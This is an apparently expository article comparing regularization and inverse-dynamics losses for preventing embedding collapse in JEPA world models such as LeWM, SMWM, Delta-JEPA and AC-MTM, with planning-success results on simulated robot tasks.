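LeWM is vulnerable to static collapse because it applies SIGReg separately at each time step, which doesn't require embeddings to change within a clip. *LeWorldModel* credits the same design choice with a benefit on Push-T, where the paths of embeddings become increasingly straight.

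The paper measures straightness as the average cosine between one step, z_{t+1} − z_t, and the next, z_{t+2} − z_{t+1}. This average is 1 if the embedding keeps moving in the same direction, 0 on average for a random walk in many dimensions, and about −0.5 if the embedding jitters randomly around a fixed point. *LeWorldModel* describes straight paths as a form of "temporal collapse" and suggests that they help planning. That is plausible, because distance to the goal falls steadily along a straight path but can rise before it falls along a winding one.

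However, a cosine ignores the length of the steps. An embedding that always drifts in the same direction scores 1 whether it moves a long way or barely at all, so high straightness can't rule out static collapse. Ruling it out would require comparing how far embeddings move within a clip with how far apart the clips are.

Temporally centered SIGReg targets that movement by subtracting the clip's average embedding from each frame's embedding and applying the Gaussian test to the result. An encoder that stores only the background can no longer satisfy the regularizer, because its embeddings are all zero after the subtraction and get the score for total collapse, about 52 for a batch of 128.

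But centering also changes which moving things the encoder tends to represent. In the one-number world with ρ = 0.9, the state changes so little over four frames that only about 12% of the variance lies within clips of that length, compared with 48% when ρ = 0.5. A centered test that requires the same variance in every direction would therefore make the encoder magnify slow variables far more than fast ones, which would raise the slow variables' prediction error. It would also not reward encoding things that stay still for a while but matter later. On Push-T, the block doesn't move while the pusher approaches it, but the planner needs its position. Centering would probably work best alongside the ordinary test, which would add a second weight to tune.

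### Distances that mislead the planner

Static backgrounds are an extreme case, but Zeng and colleagues found smaller failures of the same kind on the cube task with its normal background. They reset the simulator to the moment of a bad decision in a failed LeWM run and tried plans that the planner had rejected.

In one case, the chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from its goal, while a rejected plan would have brought it to within 1.5 cm. The encoder ranked the two outcomes wrongly even when it was given the real final images, with no predictor involved. It placed the bad outcome at a squared distance of 207 from the goal embedding and the good one at 345. The average squared distance between two unrelated draws from LeWM's target Gaussian is 384, so the nearly perfect result was almost as far from the goal as an unrelated embedding would be. The position of the arm may account for some of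 that distance, because the planner compares whole scenes, including the arm.

In another case, the encoder was right but the predictor was wrong. The real outcome of the chosen plan was 227 from the goal, but the predictor placed it 2.9 away. A planner that searches through hundreds of plans for the lowest predicted distance tends to find such errors. SIGReg can't prevent them because it acts only on the encoder's output.

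Appearance also mattered. Changing how the scene looked made one run fail, even though the arm, cube and goal were in the same places. Restoring the original appearance for just the first planning step made the run succeed.

PhyLatent's five losses address these failures. They make embeddings insensitive to appearance changes, tie them to physical positions, match predicted futures to real ones, separate the predicted results of different actions, and train the model to remove noise from future embeddings. On the cube task, the share of physical states in the wrong order fell from 45.5% to 32.8%, and planning success rose from 69.7% to 81.7%. On Reacher, the order improved by a similar amount but success stayed at 82%, so improving the order doesn't always improve planning.

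PhyLatent also gives up much of LeWM's appeal, because it needs position labels and more tuning. The labels come from the simulator's records, and a log of camera frames and motor commands doesn't contain them. Adding only the loss that uses these labels raised LeWM's average success over the four tasks from 79.9% to 81.8%, while the full method reached 86.5%, so the labels don't explain most of the gain. But the full method has five more loss weights, which the researchers set by hand for each task.

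*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why SIGReg can't detect such failures. SIGReg scores the distribution of embeddings without using the actions. Shuffling the actions in a dataset, so that each movement is paired with the wrong command, would leave the SIGReg score of every batch unchanged. Testing whether the embedding changes in the right way after an action requires pairs of embeddings and the action between them, not just the distribution of single embeddings.

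Their method, AVL, keeps SIGReg and trains in two stages. In the first, a small network learns to recover the action from the current embedding and its change. It subtracts its prediction for zero change, so it can't infer the action from the scene alone. In the second, the researchers add slight noise to some input images and train the model to predict the same future as from the clean images. They freeze the small network but keep its loss, so that the encoder can't make noisy and clean images agree by discarding information about movement.

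In Two-Room, the first stage alone raised success to 92.8% when the action loss had a large enough weight, compared with 85.2% when the weight was very small. The full method also brought the model's predictions closer to the physical effects of actions. The rank correlation between differences in predicted change and differences in actual change rose from 0.35 to 0.53, which is still far from perfect.

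The largest differences appeared when Qiao and colleagues disturbed the images during planning. With visible noise, LeWM succeeded on Push-T 15.3% of the time and AVL 81.5%, but AVL had an advantage because it had trained on weaker noise of the same kind. Changing the color saturation was a fairer test, because neither stage of AVL's training included such changes. Under that change, LeWM succeeded 14.0% of the time and AVL 62.0%.

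## Can something other than a Gaussian target prevent collapse?

Labels and pixels protect an encoder from complete collapse because training can't change them. Training can't change the actions in LeWM's recordings either. In 2026 several groups removed SIGReg and relied instead on inverse dynamics, one of PLDM's seven terms. They trained the encoder together with a small network that predicts each action from the embeddings before and after it.

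### Why a constant encoder can't recover actions

If every embedding is the same, the small network receives the same input for every transition, so it always gives the same answer. Under a squared error, the best constant answer is the average action, and the remaining error is the variance of the actions. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, base their model, SMWM, on this argument. (Balestriero also helped to develop SIGReg and LeWM.) Their loss is

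L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ‖â_t − a_t‖²

where â_t is the network's guess. A constant encoder brings the first term to zero but leaves the second at its worst sensible value.

Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, turn the task into a multiple-choice question. For each transition in the batch, the network has to pick the right action out of all N actions in the batch. It assigns a higher probability to actions closer to its guess, and the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the right one. A constant encoder forces the same list of probabilities p₁, …, p_N on every transition. Each action is the right answer exactly once, so the loss is

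−(1/N) Σ log p_i ≥ log N

which is what random guessing would give. With 128 clips of four frames, N is 384 and log N is about 5.95.

Both arguments rule out exact collapse, but the embeddings can still shrink. Suppose a dot at position x moves by an action with variance 1, plus random jitter with variance 0.1, and the encoder again multiplies x by w. The best prediction error is 0.1w². The best guess at the action has an error of 0.091 for any w other than zero, because the small network can multiply a tiny movement by a large number. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.191 at w = 1 and 0.092 at w = 0.1, but 1 at w = 0. So training still favors small embeddings, until they are so small that the small network can no longer recover the action from them. This fits Boylan and Hokamp's training logs. On Scene, a task with a robot arm and several objects, their embeddings had an average standard deviation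 of 0.24, compared with 0.99 under SIGReg.

The advantage over a constant encoder can also be small. LeWM's frames are five actions apart, and if a dot makes five independent moves of variance 1 between frames, the frames reveal only their sum. The best guess for each move is a fifth of the sum, which leaves an error of 0.8. A perfect encoder would then beat a constant one by only 20%. (Smooth motion is easier, since five identical moves can be recovered exactly.)

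### What this leaves unprotected

An action loss does not train the encoder to keep information that actions neither affect nor depend on. Ivashkov and colleagues showed this with colored dots on a white background. When the actions moved one dot, the 64-dimensional embedding varied along two directions and had practically no variance along the other 62. It still varied along two directions after they added a second dot that moved at random. Encoding that dot would have increased the prediction error without helping to recover the action.

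They then let a triangle move and turn, and changed only which of these movements the recorded actions included. When the actions included only changes in position, a decoder trained afterward on the embeddings drew a round blur in the right place, because the encoder had dropped the triangle's orientation. When the actions also included turning, the decoder drew a sharp triangle, and when there were no actions, the model collapsed.

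By the definition used so far, the dot encoder has undergone dimensional collapse, but here that's arguably a success, since the dropped directions carried nothing the planner could influence. Ivashkov and colleagues call this bias a feature, but acknowledge that a later task might need the missing information, for example about an object that a robot must avoid but never moves. The prediction loss helps preserve some of this information, since a wall that stops the dot helps predict where the dot will be. It doesn't protect information about an object that hasn't yet affected anything in the data.

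An encoder can lose information even about controllable quantities. For example, it could wrap a corridor 100 units long around a circle with a circumference of 20. Moves of up to 5 units could be recovered perfectly from the embeddings, and so could the next embedding be predicted, making both losses zero even though positions 20 units apart get the same embedding. Ivashkov and colleagues cite earlier work with a comparable counterexample for worlds with finitely many states, and they claim no guarantee for their own method. In practice, their encoder didn't have this problem and mapped a grid of dot positions to a nearly square grid of embeddings.

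The actions also have to be informative. If half of the 384 actions in a batch are "do nothing", those 192 are indistinguishable, and their loss can't fall below log 192, about 5.26. A similar problem arises when different actions have the same visible effect. Also, if the policy always acts the same way in the same situation, the network can guess the action from the scene without any record of what changed.

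Boylan and Hokamp found that the action loss lost information in puzzles where a robot arm presses buttons on a grid. Linear probes recovered the arm's pose almost perfectly from models trained with either SIGReg or the action loss. They recovered the state of the buttons with an R² of about 0.98 under SIGReg, but no better than chance under the action loss. A button changes in much the same way whichever action pressed it, so its state gives little information about the action. Planning success on the two puzzles was 50% and 52% with SIGReg, and 34% and 26% with the action loss. These are single training runs with 50 episodes each, but the probe results make the explanation convincing. *CF-JEPA* (2026) instead uses inverse dynamics to divide the latent space into a controllable and an uncontrollable part.

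### Three versions of the action loss

All three main versions train end to end with essentially LeWM's encoder and predictor, and none brings back a stop-gradient, an EMA target encoder or a pretrained encoder. Each has one loss weight, as LeWM does, and none uses the action network for planning.

| Model | Input to the action network | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMWM | Both embeddings | Squared error | 0.1 to 30, by task |
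| Delta-JEPA | Difference between the embeddings | Squared error | 10 |
| AC-MTM (Boylan and Hokamp's model) | Both embeddings | Identification within the batch | 0.3 |

SMWM's single weight needs the most tuning. Ivashkov and colleagues used 0.1 for Two-Room, 1 for the cube task, 5 for Reacher and 30 for Push-T. With the best value for Two-Room, SMWM did almost as badly on Reacher as random actions. LeWM's λ stayed the same on all four tasks.

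*Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the action network only the difference z_{t+N} − z_t, from which it has to recover all N actions in between (N is 5). A network that receives both embeddings could compute this difference itself, but it could also guess the action from the scene. If the pusher in Push-T usually heads for the block, the starting frame alone gives a fair idea of the action, and the encoder can score well without representing movement accurately. Providing only the difference removes this option, because whatever stays the same between the two embeddings cancels out.

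The restriction helped most on Push-T, where success rose from 76.5% with both embeddings to 89.1% with the difference. Success rose from 95.9% to 100% in Two-Room and by about one point or less on the other two tasks. On Push-T, setting Delta-JEPA's weight to 0 led to near-collapse and 0.1 was too weak, but success was high and fairly stable over a range of larger values, peaking at 50. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) also recovers a whole sequence of actions instead of using a regularizer, but it does so from both end embeddings.

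AC-MTM's identification loss seems to make training more reliable. Boylan and Hokamp compared it with a squared-error version modeled on SMWM. On Reacher, the squared-error version's three training runs reached success rates of 68.0%, 11.5% and 13.5%, and the two low-scoring runs had collapsed. AC-MTM's three runs reached 70.5%, 70.5% and 64.0%.

Boylan and Hokamp attribute this to the log N floor, but that explains it only partly, because squared error also has a floor and neither floor prevents shrinking. The weight may also matter. Boylan and Hokamp chose the weight for the squared-error version on Reacher and used it everywhere. Zu and colleagues, who trained SMWM for their own comparison, report 84.5% on Reacher with no sign of collapse. But one of their SMWM runs failed in Two-Room, so two groups have now seen the squared-error loss fail on some seeds. AC-MTM did not collapse in either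 group's tests on the standard tasks, but it has a second setting, a temperature of 0.1 that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar actions.

### How do they compare with LeWM?

The table gives planning success in percent, with the action-based model before the slash and the same study's LeWM after it.

| Study and model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
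| Zhang and colleagues, Delta-JEPA | 100.0 / 74.9 | 81.3 / 79.9 | 89.1 / 84.5 | 79.3 / 64.1 |
| Boylan and Hokamp, AC-MTM | 90.7 / 85.5 | 68.3 / 68.8 | 86.7 / 93.2 | 78.8 / 66.2 |
| Zu and colleagues, AC-MTM | 92.4 / 90.9 | 84.9 / 86.0 | 89.2 / 90.0 | 77.3 / 66.5 |
| Zu and colleagues, SMWM | 73.1 / 90.9 | 84.5 / 86.0 | 88.5 / 90.0 | 81.9 / 66.5 |

Ivashkov and colleagues report that SMWM roughly matched SIGReg on the first three tasks and won on the cube task by 84% to 59%.

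The cube result is the most consistent. It is also more impressive than it looks, because *LeWAM* found that a robot that does nothing succeeds in 42.7% of these episodes. The standard test checks only the cube's position, and after 25 steps the cube is often still close to where it started.

On Push-T, the action losses have mostly done slightly worse than SIGReg, which may be because their embeddings capture less about the block's orientation. The pusher's movement reveals the action, and the block's orientation matters only when the two touch. In Boylan and Hokamp's test, a linear probe recovered the orientation with an R² of 0.51 from AC-MTM and 0.79 from LeWM. Ivashkov and colleagues found 0.66 for SMWM and 0.93 with SIGReg. But a lower probe score doesn't always mean worse planning. Delta-JEPA planned better than LeWM, even though its embeddings gave a less accurate block position.

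Results for AC-MTM conflict on Scene, where the arm can move a drawer, a window, two buttons and a cube. Boylan and Hokamp measured 80.0% for AC-MTM and 58.0% for LeWM, with a gap of at least 20 points for each of three training seeds. Zu and colleagues measured a similar 57.7% for LeWM but only 60.9% for AC-MTM. Boylan and Hokamp tested every model on the same 50 tasks, which may happen to suit AC-MTM, but with that many tasks, luck in choosing them is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

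On Scene, AC-MTM predicted less accurately than LeWM relative to the variance of its embeddings. Its final error was roughly 3.5% of the variance implied by the average standard deviations, compared with 0.4% for LeWM. Boylan and Hokamp suggest that more accurate prediction may have contributed to AC-MTM's advantage, since its absolute error was about 0.002 and LeWM's about 0.004. But AC-MTM's embeddings were also about four times narrower, so its lower absolute error doesn't show that it predicted more accurately.

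### Does SIGReg still help when actions prevent collapse?

*LeWAM* provides the clearest evidence for keeping SIGReg. It trains a world model and a policy with one shared encoder. The action loss uses flow matching instead of inverse dynamics. Training mixes the next ten recorded actions with random noise and teaches the model to predict the direction from the noise to the actions, given recent frames and a goal image. This lets the model generate several plausible action sequences for the same situation.

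The action loss alone prevented collapse on Push-T. LeWM had collapsed there without SIGReg, but linear probes of LeWAM for the block had an R² of 0.88 without SIGReg and 0.90 with it. A policy loss probably preserves information about the block better than inverse dynamics does, because a good push depends on where the block is.

The researchers then compared carrying out the policy's actions directly with using them as the starting point for planning. The table shows the success rate with the policy alone, then with planning.

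| Task | With SIGReg (%) | Without SIGReg (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 82.7 → 97.3 | 69.3 → 72.0 |
| Scene | 92.0 → 97.3 | 91.3 → 93.3 |
| Puzzle | 76.0 → 80.7 | 67.3 → 75.3 |
| Cube | 99.3 → 100.0 | 99.3 → 99.3 |

On Push-T, planning added 14.7 percentage points with SIGReg and 2.7 without it. Probes found almost the same information about the block in both models, so planning probably helped less without SIGReg because of how the embedding space was arranged. Without SIGReg, the embeddings' variance was concentrated in fewer directions. Their effective rank, a measure of how many directions they use, was 10.9, compared with 42.9 with SIGReg.

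The other tasks support this only weakly. On Puzzle, planning added more without SIGReg (8.0 points against 4.7), although success was still higher with it. On Cube there was no room for improvement. The recipe lists a single training seed, so the smaller differences could be due to the choice of seed. The 25-point drop in planning success on Push-T is harder to dismiss, but it concerns one task and a policy loss. No one has published the same test for SMWM, Delta-JEPA or AC-MTM, with SIGReg added to an otherwise unchanged model.

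Zu and colleagues come closest with Σ-LeWM, which adds three losses to LeWM: the multi-step loss, a contrastive inverse-dynamics loss, and a contrastive backward-dynamics loss, where the model has to identify the earlier embedding from the later one and the action. Σ-LeWM needs no stop-gradient, EMA or pretrained encoder, but it has four loss weights: 0.09 for SIGReg, 1 for the multi-step loss, 0.1 for backward dynamics and 0.05 for inverse dynamics.

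| Model, tested by Zu and colleagues | Push-T | Two-Room | Reacher | Cube | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 90.0 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 66.5 | 57.7 |
| AC-MTM | 89.2 | 92.4 | 84.9 | 77.3 | 60.9 |
| Σ-LeWM | 94.5 | 92.4 | 86.0 | 82.6 | 80.7 |

The multi-step loss doesn't explain the 23-point gain on Scene, since LeWM with only that loss added scored 53.6%. Backward dynamics is the more likely cause. The wrong answers in that task are embeddings of frames from other clips, so the encoder benefits from keeping anything that distinguishes one clip from another, including a drawer that the current action doesn't touch. That is just the kind of information inverse dynamics neglects. (It would also reward keeping a fixed background, so it is no remedy for static collapse.)

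In a separate test on the cube task, the inverse and backward dynamics losses each improved success, and using both worked best. Replacing these contrastive losses with squared errors made the results worse, even with SIGReg preventing collapse. The contrastive form therefore seems to have benefits besides preventing collapse.

Σ-LeWM is weaker evidence for SIGReg than it appears. On the standard tasks, Zu and colleagues never set SIGReg's weight to zero, and halving it had made little difference on Push-T. They did set it to zero on two further tasks, assembling gears and stacking cubes. Σ-LeWM then succeeded at assembling gears 74.9% of the time, compared with 10.9% for LeWM. The paper leaves unclear whether the zero weight also applied to the LeWM baseline. If it did, the baseline had no protection against collapse, and we can learn little about SIGReg from the comparison.

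### What can these comparisons separate?

Planning success depends on more than avoiding collapse. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well distances between embeddings match differences in the parts of the state that matter for the task. The rank correlation for LeWM was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on the cube task, even though probes could recover most of the state, compared with 0.70 and 0.46 for DINO-WM. They then kept SIGReg and added a loss that uses the simulator's records to align embedding distances with these state differences. With one of their planners, success rose by 2.5 to 10.2 points across five tasks.

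This offers another explanation for why action losses do so well on the cube task. Under SIGReg, the positions of the gripper and the cube probably contribute little to the planner's distance, like the dot's position in Two-Room. SMWM's variance is concentrated in a few directions that mostly track those positions. Neither method has collapsed in these comparisons, so SMWM may perform better because its distances suit the task, not because it is better at preventing collapse.

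LeWM's baseline scores also differ between studies. Across the three studies in the comparison table, LeWM scored 74.9%, 85.5% and 90.9% on Two-Room and 79.9%, 68.8% and 86.0% on Reacher. These ranges are wider than most of the gaps between methods. Zhang and colleagues trained every model for 50 epochs, while Boylan and Hokamp used 10, which may explain some of the spread.

In the SMWM paper, Ivashkov and colleagues tuned SMWM's weight for each task but kept SIGReg's at 0.09, which favored SMWM. They also trained with batches of 256. If their SIGReg includes the usual batch-size factor, this batch size made it twice as strong as in LeWM's original setup, equivalent to a λ of 0.18 there. That λ is close to the upper end of the range that worked on Push-T, and the best value for the cube task is unknown.

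Even so, tuning and baselines probably don't fully explain the cube result. Across the four studies that replaced SIGReg with an action loss or reran such models, LeWM scored 59% to 67% on the cube task, while the action-based models scored 77% to 84%.
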